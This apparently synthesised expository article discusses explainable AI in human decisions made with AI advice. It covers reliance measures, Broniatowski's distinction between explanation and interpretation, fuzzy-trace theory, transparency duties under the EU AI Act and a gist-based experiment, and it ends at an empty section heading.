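# What explanations of AI outputs can achieve for the human who acts on them

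## Deciding with AI advice: the situation and its measures

In AI-advised decision-making, a person receives the output of an AI system and makes the decision. A judge deciding on bail sees a score for the risk of a new offence, a doctor sees an estimate of the chance that a patient will return to hospital after discharge, and a lender sees a recommendation to approve or refuse a loan. The system is usually a machine-learning model, a program that draws statistical patterns from past cases and applies them to new ones. Such a model may contain millions of adjustable numbers, so the people who receive its outputs can seldom tell how it arrived at them. Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of research that tries to explain how AI systems arrive at their outputs.

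### From case to decision

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes deciding with AI advice in two steps. First, the model produces a recommendation for a case, possibly with an explanation, meaning an account of how or why the system produced that output. Then a person makes the final decision using the facts of the case, the recommendation and any explanation. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) calls this person the human-in-the-loop and includes the power to override the recommendation in the definition. In high-stakes work, this person is also accountable for the result.

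*Explain to Decide* (Rogha, 2023) describes a good example from child protection. US agencies received an estimated 3,987,000 referrals about possible abuse or neglect in 2021 and investigated 51.5% of them. For each referral, a specialist decides whether to investigate or only record the report. In several places, including Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the specialist has the output of a predictive risk model. Investigating a family that has done nothing wrong can cause lasting psychological harm and lead to a parent losing their job, while dismissing a report of real abuse leaves the child in the abusive situation.

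*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) cites high stakes and legal and ethical limits on letting a system act alone as reasons to keep a person in the process. Another reason is the hope that people will catch the model's mistakes. Explanations could help them do this, because a reader who sees that an explanation makes no sense might know to distrust the advice.

Suppose the risk model gives a referral a high score, and the explanation lists four earlier referrals and the age of the child as the inputs that raised the score most. The specialist needs to know whether to send somebody to the house. The explanation describes how the score arose. How far an account of that sort can help a person who needs to know what to do is the central question about explanations in this setting, and researchers have given conflicting answers to it. (Explanations have other uses,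 such as finding faults in a model during development or auditing it for a regulator, and success there would not settle the matter for the specialist.)

### Kinds of explanation

Loans make a convenient example because a few numbers describe each case. In the experiment in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022), participants saw six facts about each application: the borrower's monthly income and credit score, and the loan's amount, interest rate, repayment period in months and monthly instalment. In the example used here, a model recommends refusing one such application.

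A feature attribution scores how much each of those facts contributed to the output, for example "credit score, 45 points towards refusal; monthly income, 20 points towards approval". The two most widely used methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME varies the input slightly, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to those changes around that one case. SHAP divides the output among the inputs using a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. Both methods use only the model's inputs and outputs, so they work on models that nobody can read directly, but their scores only approximate what the model does.

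For text, the same idea means highlighting the most influential words, for example in a review. For images, it means a heatmap, such as a chest X-ray with a red patch over the part of the lung that most affected the diagnosis. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, made their heatmaps by occlusion. They blacked out a square of 20 by 20 pixels, recorded how much the model's score for its chosen answer changed, then shifted the square by 10 pixels and repeated this across the whole image. Strong colour marks the places where covering the image changed the score a lot, in either direction.

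A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the input that would have changed the output, such as "with a loan of $8,000 instead of $10,000, the model would have recommended approval". Explanations by example show other cases alongside the current one, for example "of the five past borrowers most similar to this applicant, four defaulted". Some versions pick the cases that most influenced the model during training, which a loan officer may not consider similar.

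Another approach is to use a model simple enough to read, so that no separate explanation is needed. The whole model might be a single rule, such as "refuse if the credit score is below 640 and the instalment exceeds a fifth of monthly income". Anyone can apply the rule by hand and see where the recommendation came from.

Explanations can also be written in ordinary language, such as "The applicant has a modest income and a poor record of repayment, so this instalment is likely to prove too much." Human experts can write these rationales, but language models now produce most of them, and cheaply. Cohen and colleagues, for example, asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to explain its choice in three or four lines. A rationale produced this way may give good reasons for an answer without showing whether those reasons influenced the answer.

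The newest kind of explanation comes from reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. On the loan, these steps might read: "The instalment is $610 and the income $2,900, so the instalment takes 21%; the limit is 20%; refuse." In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) distinguish the reasoning trace, which is the intermediate text itself, from the form in which a user sees it, such as a plain chain of steps or a plan followed by its execution. Developers first had models write such steps because they improved the answers, and people began using them as explanations later. Lim and colleagues do not treat a trace as a faithful record of the model's internal computation.

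Most of these examples are local explanations, which concern a single output. A global explanation describes the model as a whole, for instance by ranking the facts that matter most across all applicants. A readable model is a global explanation, though it can also explain a single case. The two kinds are easy to confuse in practice. In the experiment by Jakubik and colleagues, one group saw importance scores beside each recommendation, but the researchers had calculated the scores for the entire model. A lender can learn from such scores that credit history generally has a large influence on the model's recommendations, but not why the model recommended refusing a particular applicant.

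Many systems also display a confidence figure, such as "82% likely to default". The figure does not explain how the system produced the output, but it takes almost no effort to show, so experimenters often use it as the baseline that an explanation has to beat.

### Measuring what people do with advice

To test whether an explanation helps, researchers give people cases with known answers and compare the people who see the explanation with those who see only the advice. The model has to be wrong on some cases so that there are errors for people to catch. Cohen and colleagues, for example, chose ten visual puzzles, of which the model had answered six correctly and four incorrectly.

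They then report two rates, agreement with correct advice and error recovery. Agreement with correct advice is how often the person gives the AI's answer when it is right. Error recovery is how often the person reaches the right answer when the AI's answer is wrong. The corresponding failures are under-reliance (rejecting right advice) and over-reliance (accepting wrong advice). In a yes-or-no decision, anyone who rejects wrong advice gives the right answer, so the rates of error recovery and over-reliance add up to 100%. The visual puzzles had eight possible answers, so a person could reject the AI's wrong answer and pick another wrong one.

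Accuracy follows from the two rates. Let *p* be the AI's accuracy, the share of cases on which its advice is right. Then:

team accuracy = *p* × agreement with correct advice + (1 − *p*) × error recovery

The first product is the share of all cases in which the advice was right and the person took it. The second is the share in which the advice was wrong and the person still decided correctly. These are the only two kinds of correct final decision, so the equation holds by definition for any task and any explanation.

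Fok and Weld use an example to show that recovering from wrong AI advice takes more than recognizing that it is wrong. Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 classes with help from an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Both always know whether the AI is right, and they classify the image themselves when it is wrong. Working alone, Avery gets 80% right and Blake 50%. With the AI, Avery reaches 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% and Blake 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%. They judge the advice equally well, so the gap between them comes from how well each classifies images after rejecting it.

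The two rates can also move in opposite directions, for example when an explanation makes people more willing to accept whatever the model recommends. In the invented figures below, agreement with correct advice rises from 85% to 95%, while error recovery falls from 50% to 20%.

| | Agreement with correct advice | Error recovery | Team accuracy if the AI is right on 80% of cases | Team accuracy if the AI is right on 60% of cases |
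|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 85% | 50% | 78% | 71% |
| Advice with explanation | 95% | 20% | 80% | 65% |

With the better AI, accuracy is 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 50 = 78% with advice alone and 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 20 = 80% with the explanation. Judged by accuracy alone, the explanation is a modest success, but in every 100 cases people now accept 16 of the AI's 20 errors, up from 10. With the weaker AI, the same change in behaviour lowers accuracy by six points. On these figures, the explanation leaves accuracy unchanged when the AI is right on 75% of cases, so an experimenter could make it look helpful or harmful just by choosing the test cases.

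Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, but in the child-protection example a missed case can do far more harm than a needless inquiry. A team might then rightly accept lower accuracy in exchange for fewer missed cases.

### Doing better than either alone

A more demanding standard is complementary performance, in which the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. Bansal and colleagues favour it on practical grounds, because if the AI would score higher by itself, accuracy is no reason to add the person. By the equation above, the team beats the AI when the person corrects more errors than they reject correct recommendations. In the first row of the table, the AI is right on 80 cases in 100, and people correct 10 errors but reject 12 correct recommendations, so the AI would have done better without them. The condition becomes harder to meet as models improve. When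 the AI is right 90% of the time, for each percentage point of its correct recommendations that people reject, they must correct more than nine percentage points of its errors.

How often people follow AI advice overall is a poor measure of how well they decide. Jakubik and colleagues had each participant decide on 12 loan applications, eight with correct recommendations and four with wrong ones. A participant who followed the advice eight times could score 100% by following only the correct recommendations, or 33% by following all four wrong ones and four correct ones. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) makes this distinction by defining reliance as the probability of following a recommendation and measuring separately how well people tell good advice from bad.

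### What the person would have done anyway

Another weakness of agreement as a measure is that people may have already reached the same conclusion as the AI. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two alternatives. The switch fraction measures how often people drop their first answer and adopt the AI's. Weight of advice measures how far people move their numerical estimates toward the AI's. For example, someone who first says 100, hears 200 from the AI and settles on 150 has moved halfway.

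Both require the person to answer before the advice appears, which allows finer definitions. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) reserves "over-reliance" for people who start out right, receive wrong advice and change their minds. Someone who was already wrong and received the same wrong answer from the AI does not count, because nobody can tell whether the advice made any difference. The broader definition does count that person, because they accepted wrong advice. Two experiments can therefore report different rates of over-reliance for identical behaviour. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found the field split almost evenly between the broader and the narrower approach.

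Schoeffer and colleagues observe that many real decisions don't include a step where people give a first answer, since the recommendation is on the screen from the start, and that people who have committed to an answer may cling to it. But a first answer provides a baseline for measuring error recovery, which is important because the cases a model gets wrong may be hard for people too. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) therefore compares each person's final accuracy on the cases with wrong advice with their accuracy on those cases before the advice. A recovery rate of 40% is a large loss if people got 70% of those cases right unaided, but no loss if they got 40% right.

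None of these measures captures trust, which is an attitude towards a system that researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is what people do with the system's advice, and a clerk short of time may follow that advice without trusting the system. Raees and Papangelis found questionnaires of some kind alongside the behavioural measures in 20 of their 22 experiments, but they caution that high ratings do not show that people relied on the AI appropriately. They also report that the participants in 20 of the 22 were laypeople or crowd workers, who do short online tasks for pay, and that in nearly half the task was unrelated to the participants' expertise. Rates measured on such participants are weak evidence about a judge or a child-protection specialist.

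## Explanation, justification and interpretation

For the child-protection specialist, knowing how a risk score arose is different from knowing what it means for the decision. Broniatowski (2021) treats these as separate needs with separate standards of success. His report, *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, was published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and takes its definitions from experimental psychology.

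An explanation, in these terms, describes the mechanism that led to an output. It succeeds if the system actually worked that way, regardless of what the output means to anyone. An interpretation is the meaning a person draws from the output to make a decision, and it is judged against the system's purpose and that person's goals and values. Explanations tend to be detailed, which suits the engineers who repair or improve a system. An interpretation should include only as much detail as the decision needs.

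Broniatowski gives the example of a car's "check engine" light. The explanation for the light is that the car's internal program detected irregularities in the flow of fuel. To the driver, the light means that the car needs to go to a mechanic. The driver can act sensibly knowing only this, but may not know from the explanation alone whether the irregularities matter.

A bad system can also have a good explanation. Suppose a classifier is meant to sort job applicants by merit and marks one of them "not eligible". An engineer could describe exactly how the algorithm compared this applicant with the reference candidates from its training data. But if the classifier in effect sorts people by age or race, it fails at its purpose even though the description is exact.

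### A rejected tenant and a sore throat

In Broniatowski's rental example, a logistic regression algorithm recommends that a landlord reject an applicant. The algorithm multiplies each fact about a case by a fixed number (its coefficient), adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The explanation is the calculation for this applicant, which gives a probability of a successful tenancy below the cutoff. An analyst who studies the sum might notice that the length of the applicant's rental history contributed most.

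The interpretation is that the applicant is a risk because there is no record of them paying rent. Understanding this takes some knowledge of renting but none of machine learning. The applicant can also act on it by building up a rental history. Both accounts mention rental history, but people can apply the criterion more flexibly than the formula does. For example, a landlord can disregard the lack of rental history if they know the applicant has owned a home for twenty years.

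In the medical example, a system advises doctors on antibiotics for infections of the nose and throat. For one patient, it estimates a 5–10% chance that the illness is bacterial. Antibiotics do not work on viruses, so the system recommends neither antibiotics nor further tests.

| Explanation | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The model uses ten signs, including fever, swollen lymph nodes, cough and a runny nose. | Antibiotics would almost certainly not help this patient. |
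| It multiplies the value of each sign by a coefficient and adds up the results. | They could cause uncomfortable side effects. |
| The total corresponds to a 5–10% chance of a bacterial infection, which is too low for the model to recommend tests or antibiotics. | Needless use promotes antibiotic resistance, which could harm other people. |

Suppose the formula starts at −2.0, adds 0.9 for fever and 0.6 for swollen lymph nodes, and subtracts 1.2 for a cough and 0.8 for a runny nose. A patient with all four signs scores −2.5, which the logistic function turns into a probability of 1 / (1 + e^2.5), or about 7.6%. The doctor can reproduce this output exactly, but the calculation does not show whether 7.6% is low enough to withhold treatment.

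That depends on what is at stake. Let *p* be the chance of a bacterial infection, *B* the benefit of antibiotics to a patient who has one, and *H* the harm of giving them to a patient who does not, including the harm to others through resistance. Prescribing is worthwhile when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, or *B* / *H* > (1 − *p*) / *p*

At a 10% chance, the benefit *B* must be more than 9 times the harm *H*, and at 5%, more than 19 times. The model's coefficients include neither *B* nor *H*. Broniatowski notes that an expert might still prescribe, because this patient is unusually prone to bacterial infection or because it seems better to be safe than sorry. Such a doctor can accept the whole explanation and still disagree about what it means for the patient.

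Broniatowski bases the distinction on fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological theory that people hold the same information in mind at several levels of precision. In *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning*, Gleaves, Schwartz and Broniatowski (2020) looked for the distinction in users' experience. They had 43 people try prototype software for building machine-learning models and then rate it on a long questionnaire. Using factor analysis, which groups questions that people tend to answer alike, they found that questions about making sense of the results and questions about explaining how the system produced them formed separate groups, with a correlation of only 0.33.

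The analysis gives modest support. It sorted 39 questionnaire items into two groups using the answers of 43 people, too few for the groups to be stable. One item, about explaining the reasoning behind predictions, belonged to both groups. The ratings also record how well people felt they understood the software, which may differ from how well they actually understood it.

### Reasons for an answer

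Many of the texts that accompany AI outputs fit neither definition well. A language model might write beside the antibiotic recommendation, "This patient has a cough and a runny nose, which point to a virus, and antibiotics do nothing against viruses." This is a justification, a term that Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) takes from Biran and Cotton and defines as an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how anyone reached it. The sentence about the virus supports the recommendation even if the model reached that recommendation in some other way.

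An accurate explanation of a model's output may not justify it. If a model recommends refusing a loan because a clerk left one box on the form empty, the empty box explains the recommendation, but it is no reason to think the applicant would default.

People give justifications in place of explanations too. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) mentions college admissions, where words like "leadership" and "originality" have often disguised racial or gender discrimination. Lipton also describes a system in which one model chooses actions and a second, trained on human players' explanations, puts the strategy into words. The second model's explanations may sound right without describing the first model's decisions.

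A single reply can describe how a decision was made and also give grounds for it. Broniatowski imagines a landlord telling an applicant that the rejection was due to a missing rental history, and adding that people without one are riskier because nobody has seen them pay rent on time. If the landlord really objected to the applicant's surname, the stated reason for the rejection is false, but this doesn't affect whether the claim about risk is true.

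Justification also overlaps with interpretation. The side effects and the resistance in the right-hand column of the table are reasons not to prescribe, so that column is partly a justification. But a justification argues for a particular answer, whereas an interpretation is formed by a particular person facing a decision. Strictly, a system can only offer a text from which the reader forms an interpretation. The doctor who reads all three lines and still prescribes has understood the justification and decided that other things matter more.

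### Rival uses of the words

Other researchers use the same words in ways that conflict with Broniatowski's and with one another. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) contrasts interpretable models with explanations of "black boxes", which are models too complicated or secret for people to read. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability in terms of explaining, and Miller treats interpretability and explainability as the same thing. *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (2020) reports that Gilpin and colleagues define interpretability as a part of explainability. *Explainable Versus Interpretable AI in Healthcare* (Moser and Sariyar, 2025), which is about medical chatbots, adds the term "understanding".

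NIST kept Broniatowski's distinction in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. In the framework, explainability concerns how a system works, and interpretability concerns what its output means given the system's purpose.

| | Interpretable, interpretation | Explainable, explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Broniatowski | What an output means for a purpose and a user | How the system produced the output |
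| Rudin | A model whose form its designers restricted so that people can use it | A second model, built afterwards to imitate a black box |
| Lipton | Several distinct ideas, including transparency | Information given after the fact, which may not show how the model works |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | The ability to explain or present something in understandable terms | No settled definition |
| Miller | How well an observer can understand the cause of a decision | One way of gaining that understanding |
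| Moser and Sariyar | An explanation adapted to its audience | An account of the process behind an output |

The confusion extends to justification. *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019) reports that Biran and Cotton identify a branch of research called "prediction interpretation and justification", which covers what Lipton calls post-hoc explanations. All three words are thus used for the same set of techniques.

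Much of this disagreement is about terminology. For example, Rudin would call the loan model that consists of one rule about the credit score and the instalment interpretable. Lipton would call it transparent, meaning that a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. In Broniatowski's terms, the rule provides an explanation, and whether a lender can interpret the refusal is a separate question. All three could still agree on what the rule does and what a lender can learn by reading it.

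Even if researchers agreed on vocabulary, they would still disagree about two questions. The first is whether a given account describes the model at all. Rudin argues that an imitation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original. The second is whether an accurate account of the model's process helps a person decide. Definitions based on understanding the model tend to obscure this question, because someone can understand a model perfectly and still not know what to do with its output.

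The tests that Doshi-Velez and Kim propose illustrate the gap. In one, people see an explanation and an input and have to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. A lender with the one-line rule would pass every time, but this wouldn't show that the lender could spot borrowers who default. Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend trials in which experts use the explanation in their real work, such as doctors making diagnoses. Only such trials measure whether the explanation helps with the decision. Broniatowski's vocabulary is useful because it distinguishes help with predicting the model from help with the decision.

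### "Interpret" in the EU AI Act

The wording also matters in law. The European Union's AI Act, published in 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used for credit scoring and recruitment. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions for use must cover, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. Under a separate item, they must also include information that enables deployers to interpret the output.

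Article 14, in the same European Commission edition, deals with the people who oversee the system. The provider must supply it in such a way that they can "correctly interpret" its output, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override it. (An applicant's own right to an explanation is a different matter.)

Neither article defines "explain" or "interpret". The separate items in Article 13 fit Broniatowski's distinction well. A bank could receive feature attributions for every refusal and still not know what default rate a score represents or which kinds of borrower the figures hold for. But Article 14 also mentions "interpretation tools and methods", and in much of the technical literature that phrase would cover attribution software. A provider might then argue that an account of the process is enough. The word "correctly" counts against this reading, since a loan officer can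 recite the attributions and still misunderstand what the score means.

Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight. Those standards could have clarified what the duty to enable interpretation requires. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one has appeared, on quality management.

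The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists no amendments to the text of Articles 13 and 14. The amendments do allow the Commission to limit both articles for some products where other EU law gives equal protection. Systems already in use on the new dates stay exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private bank could therefore keep its present credit model outside both articles as long as it never significantly changes the model's design.

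### Where the distinction comes under strain

Broniatowski's example of a weather forecast suggests that people can interpret a model's output without an explanation of how the model works, but that an explanation can improve the interpretation for someone able to use it. The model is trained on hourly rainfall near a beach. A person with no knowledge of meteorology sees its figures, concludes that there is essentially no chance of rain, and goes to the beach. This person relies on forecasts having been about right in the past, but does not need to know how the model works. A meteorologist looks at the model's equations, recognizes an approaching cold front and makes other plans.

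A doctor can have a model's full list of coefficients and learn nothing about what to prescribe. The list may even mislead. Lipton notes that a model can associate flu vaccination with either a higher or a lower risk of flu, depending on whether its inputs also include old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Vulnerable people are more likely to get vaccinated, so if no other input identifies them, vaccination will stand in for vulnerability. A doctor who read the positive coefficient as advice against vaccination would badly misinterpret it, despite correctly understanding how the model calculates risk.

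The hardest case for the distinction between explanation and interpretation is a picture of a husky that an image classifier labelled a wolf. The attribution method LIME showed that the label depended on the snow in the background. Broniatowski presents this as information for developers who need to debug a classifier, but it also changes what the output means to anyone who relies on it. Someone who took "wolf" as a reason to keep away from the animal learns that the label indicates little more than snow in the picture. If learning the mechanism can change the meaning this much, perhaps nobody can fully separate explanation from interpretation.

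Lipton describes a model, studied by Caruana and colleagues, that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. Asthma patients in the data did die less often, because they had received more aggressive treatment. A doctor deciding who needs urgent care would naturally take a low score to mean that the patient can wait. If the doctor learns that asthma lowered the score, and knows how hospitals treat such patients, they will see that the score means the patient is likely to survive if treated intensively.

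These cases show that explanations can change interpretations, but the two are distinct because either can vary while the other stays fixed. A faulty sensor and an irregular flow of fuel are different explanations of the engine light, but the driver goes to the mechanic in both cases. The snow is a single explanation, but it leads a developer to collect pictures of wolves on grass and a hiker to take another look at the animal. A person may use an explanation as evidence to form an interpretation, just as they may use the model's record or the sight of the dog.

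The person also needs to know very little about the mechanism in these cases. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial system that estimates the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, but the seriousness of the current crime is not among them, and many judges may be unaware of this. A judge who assumes that the score already reflects a brutal assault will misread it. One sentence beside the score, stating that it leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, would prevent this mistake, but a judge might miss that sentence in an account of all the other factors.

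Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people need explanations when the formal problem given to the machine leaves out part of what they care about. The pneumonia model predicted deaths under the care patients had received, but the doctor wants to know who needs that care. Doshi-Velez and Kim think systems for sorting post or avoiding aircraft collisions can do without explanations, either because mistakes have no serious consequences or because long study and use have shown that the systems work. In those cases, people can interpret the output correctly without knowing where it came from.

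Even where the mechanism matters, the reader has to know enough to draw a conclusion from it. Viewers could learn something from the snow only because they already knew that it is not part of a wolf. Rudin shows an image of a husky with two heatmaps, one of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and one of the evidence for "transverse flute". The heatmaps look almost identical, so a viewer who sees either one learns where the network found its evidence but cannot tell whether the label makes sense.

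## How people turn an output into a decision

Drawing a conclusion from an output is quite different from computing it. The antibiotic model applies the same formula to every patient, so the same signs always give the same figure, such as 7.6%. The doctor takes in the figure but also interprets it as something like "a low chance" or "still some chance", and usually decides whether to prescribe based on one of these simpler versions.

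Broniatowski's distinction between explanation and interpretation comes from fuzzy-trace theory, which grew out of research on memory and reasoning by the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd. According to the theory, people form both a verbatim representation, which is a precise mental record of the information as given (such as "7.6%"), and a gist, which is a simple representation of its basic meaning (such as "a low chance"). They prefer to base decisions on the gist.

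### From figure to choice

*When Irrational Biases Are Smart* (Reyna, 2018) describes how people choose between options by representing them at several levels of precision at once. Categorical gist, the crudest level, distinguishes some of a quantity from none. Ordinal gist distinguishes more from less, and the verbatim level contains the actual figures. People tend to rely on the simplest level at which the options differ. They then recall values from long-term memory that this representation cues, such as "saving lives is good", and pick the option that best fits those values.

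Suppose the child-protection specialist has two referrals, with risk scores of 4% and 19%, and time to investigate only one. Both children face some risk, so the specialist can't choose between them using categorical gist, the difference between some risk and none. The specialist instead uses ordinal gist, the difference between less risk and more, and visits the second child's family. If the first score had been 0%, categorical gist would have been enough.

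The best-known evidence comes from a problem by Tversky and Kahneman, in which a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. On average, 400 people die under either programme. Most people choose the certain one. But when the same programmes are described by how many people die, so that "400 people will die" under the first and there is a one-third chance that nobody dies under the second, most people gamble. Psychologists call this reversal the framing effect. According to fuzzy-trace theory, people compare saving some with possibly saving none in the first version, and some deaths with possibly no deaths in the second.

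The Allais paradox shows people moving from one level of gist to the next. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, although the gamble is worth $390,000 more on average. They decide by categorical gist, because only the gamble can leave them with nothing. When the choice is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, many of the same people choose the chance of $5 million. Either option can now leave them with nothing, so they fall back on ordinal gist. Five million is clearly more than one million, while 10% and 11% are about the same.

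Equal changes in a number can mean very different things. Reyna and Brainerd, in *Numeracy, gist, literal thinking and the value of nothing in decision making*, give the example of a driver's blood alcohol level. A rise from 0.04 to 0.06 is as large as a rise from 0.06 to 0.08, but in many US jurisdictions only the second makes the driver criminally impaired. Likewise, a fall in cancer risk from 1% to 0% means more to people than a fall from 5% to 4%.

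How people categorize a probability can settle a decision that the number leaves open. Reyna reports that many emergency patients and doctors agree with the idea "why not take a risk" when considering antibiotics, even when they know that the illness is probably viral. In this gist, the patient is certainly ill now, and antibiotics offer some chance of a cure. Broniatowski's gist is that antibiotics have virtually no chance of helping. A 5–10% chance of a bacterial infection fits both gists equally well, but they lead to opposite decisions. Anyone who rounds 7.6% down to "virtually none" has implicitly decided that the possible benefit does not outweigh the harm.

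### Meaning does not come from detail alone

According to fuzzy-trace theory, people form verbatim and gist representations of a figure separately and in parallel, rather than storing the figure first and then simplifying it. *Explaining "Memory Free" Reasoning*, an early statement of the theory, cites studies of children's logical, mathematical and pragmatic inferences in which accurate reasoning did not depend on remembering the facts accurately. Reyna (2012), in *A new intuitionism*, mentions findings in which worse verbatim memory was even associated with better reasoning. If people worked out the gist from stored details each time, losing the details should have made their reasoning worse.

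Memory experiments support the same conclusion. *Evaluating the validity of the simplified conjoint-recognition model* describes someone who has read the words "pine", "oak" and "willow" and must say whether "maple" was among them. A verbatim trace of the words lets the person reject "maple", while the gist ("a few trees") can lead them to accept it. People also lose access to verbatim traces sooner than to the gist, so a doctor who saw a risk score in the morning may remember by the afternoon only that it was low.

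These findings are good evidence that the two kinds of memory are separate once formed. They are weaker evidence that the two form separately during reading, because a person could work out that 7.6% is low, remember that conclusion and forget the number. Either way, a more precise figure, or a list of the coefficients behind it, gives someone using AI advice more verbatim detail, but they still need background knowledge to see what it means.

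### What an expert sees in a classifier's results

Broniatowski illustrates the role of background knowledge with invented test results for several classifiers. In the example, a computer scientist has to choose one for a social media platform that wants to remove malicious accounts automatically.

An expert reads a classifier's accuracy of 52.4% as essentially no accuracy, because a coin flip would give 50%, though a novice might see a modest success. To read it this way, the expert must know that there are only two classes and that the test data contain equal numbers of each. The expert also sees some accuracy in the classifier that looks worst of all, which is right only 26.7% of the time, because reversing every answer would make it right 73.3% of the time.

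A third classifier has a precision of 1.000, meaning every account it marked as malicious was malicious. Precision matters here because removing an innocent user's account is worse than missing a malicious one, so a novice might pick this classifier at once. The expert finds the score "too good to be true". A classifier that marked only three accounts out of thousands, all of them correctly, would have perfect precision but be almost useless.

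In each case the expert's category is simpler than the number but takes more knowledge to reach. The category also depends on the purpose. With 10,000 test cases, a score of 52.4% would be far enough above 50% to rule out luck. A trader making thousands of small bets might be very happy with that score, but it would be useless for deciding whose accounts to remove.

Fuzzy-trace theory predicts that people rely more on gist as they gain experience in a field, because they learn which distinctions matter and which details they can ignore. Broniatowski cites NASA engineers who sort decisions about cargo launches into "costly" and "costless". Experts still take in the figures and can use them when gist alone is not enough to choose between the options.

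But relying on gist also exposes experts to its biases. Reyna, Roue and colleagues (2025), in *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased*, gave framing and Allais problems to 259 certified public accountants and 648 students. The accountants work with probabilities and are trained in expected value, yet they showed both effects. Their framing effect was not distinctively smaller for business problems than for the disease problem, and their choices in the Allais problems resembled the students'. An expert who reads an AI's risk score may therefore be just as sensitive to its wording as a layperson.

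Reyna calls such biases smart because, in several studies, people who showed them also reported taking fewer unhealthy risks in everyday life. These correlations do not show that the biases themselves protect anyone. Reyna also warns against ignoring expected value altogether, as patients do when they refuse a drug with very small risks and then suffer an almost certain and irreversible loss of function.

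### An experiment with a bottom line

If people base their decisions on the gist of an output, telling them what the output means should help more than telling them how the system calculated it. Gleaves and Broniatowski tested this on 205 online workers in *Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making* (2024). The participants used Information Tracer, a tool that tracks how a web link spreads on social media, to judge whether a link was part of a coordinated misinformation campaign. Three of the tool's figures are relevant to that judgment: the number of platforms the link reached, the average number of tweets posted by each user who shared it, and the share of the tweets that came from the most active 10% of accounts.

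Everyone received a tutorial on how the tool computes these figures. For example, a link counts as having spread to a platform once it has more than 100 interactions there. A randomly chosen group also received a section called "The Bottom Line" on what the figures mean for the decision. According to this section, a high platform score might indicate a campaign, because spreading to more platforms exposes more people to manipulation, and most links score 1 or lower.

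Each participant then rated one of three links on a scale from −3 to +3. One was above average on all the figures and clearly looked like part of a campaign. Another was at or below average on all of them. The third was ambiguous, with one figure well above average and two that were not. All three led to articles containing misinformation about COVID-19, so participants had to judge how the link had spread rather than whether the article was true.

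The effect of the bottom line differed between the three links (F(2,199) = 3.74, p = .03). People who had read it rated the clear campaign link higher and the clearly innocent link lower. It had no effect on the average rating across the links (F(1,199) = 0.35, p = .55), so it did not simply make people more suspicious. The interaction was small, accounting for about 4% of the variation left after the other effects (partial eta squared = .04), compared with 24% for the choice of link. The result held when the researchers controlled for whether participants had reported the tool's figures correctly, so misreading the numbers does not explain it.

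Readers of the bottom line also rated the ambiguous link as more suspicious, and their ratings of it did not differ significantly from those of the clear campaign link. This fits fuzzy-trace theory, since both links showed some sign of a campaign and the innocent one showed none. Whether this is an improvement depends on how suspicious links are handled. Treating "possibly" as "yes" does little harm if a person then checks every suspicious link, but if the platform deletes those links, it could remove many innocent ones.

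The experiment is seriously confounded because the group with the bottom line had a longer tutorial, and the researchers could not measure how long people spent reading. Gleaves and Broniatowski point out that this group read the technical tutorial as well, so tiredness cannot explain why the other group did worse, but spending more time on the task could still have helped. Also, only one group was told that high values are a warning sign. The study therefore shows that people use figures better when they know what to look for, but not that the simple wording helped.

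The researchers classified the three links by the tool's own figures, without independent evidence of who had spread them, so better discrimination here means closer agreement with those figures. The experiment had no cases in which the tool was wrong, so it cannot show whether a bottom line helps people recover from such errors.

### Differences in numeracy and confidence

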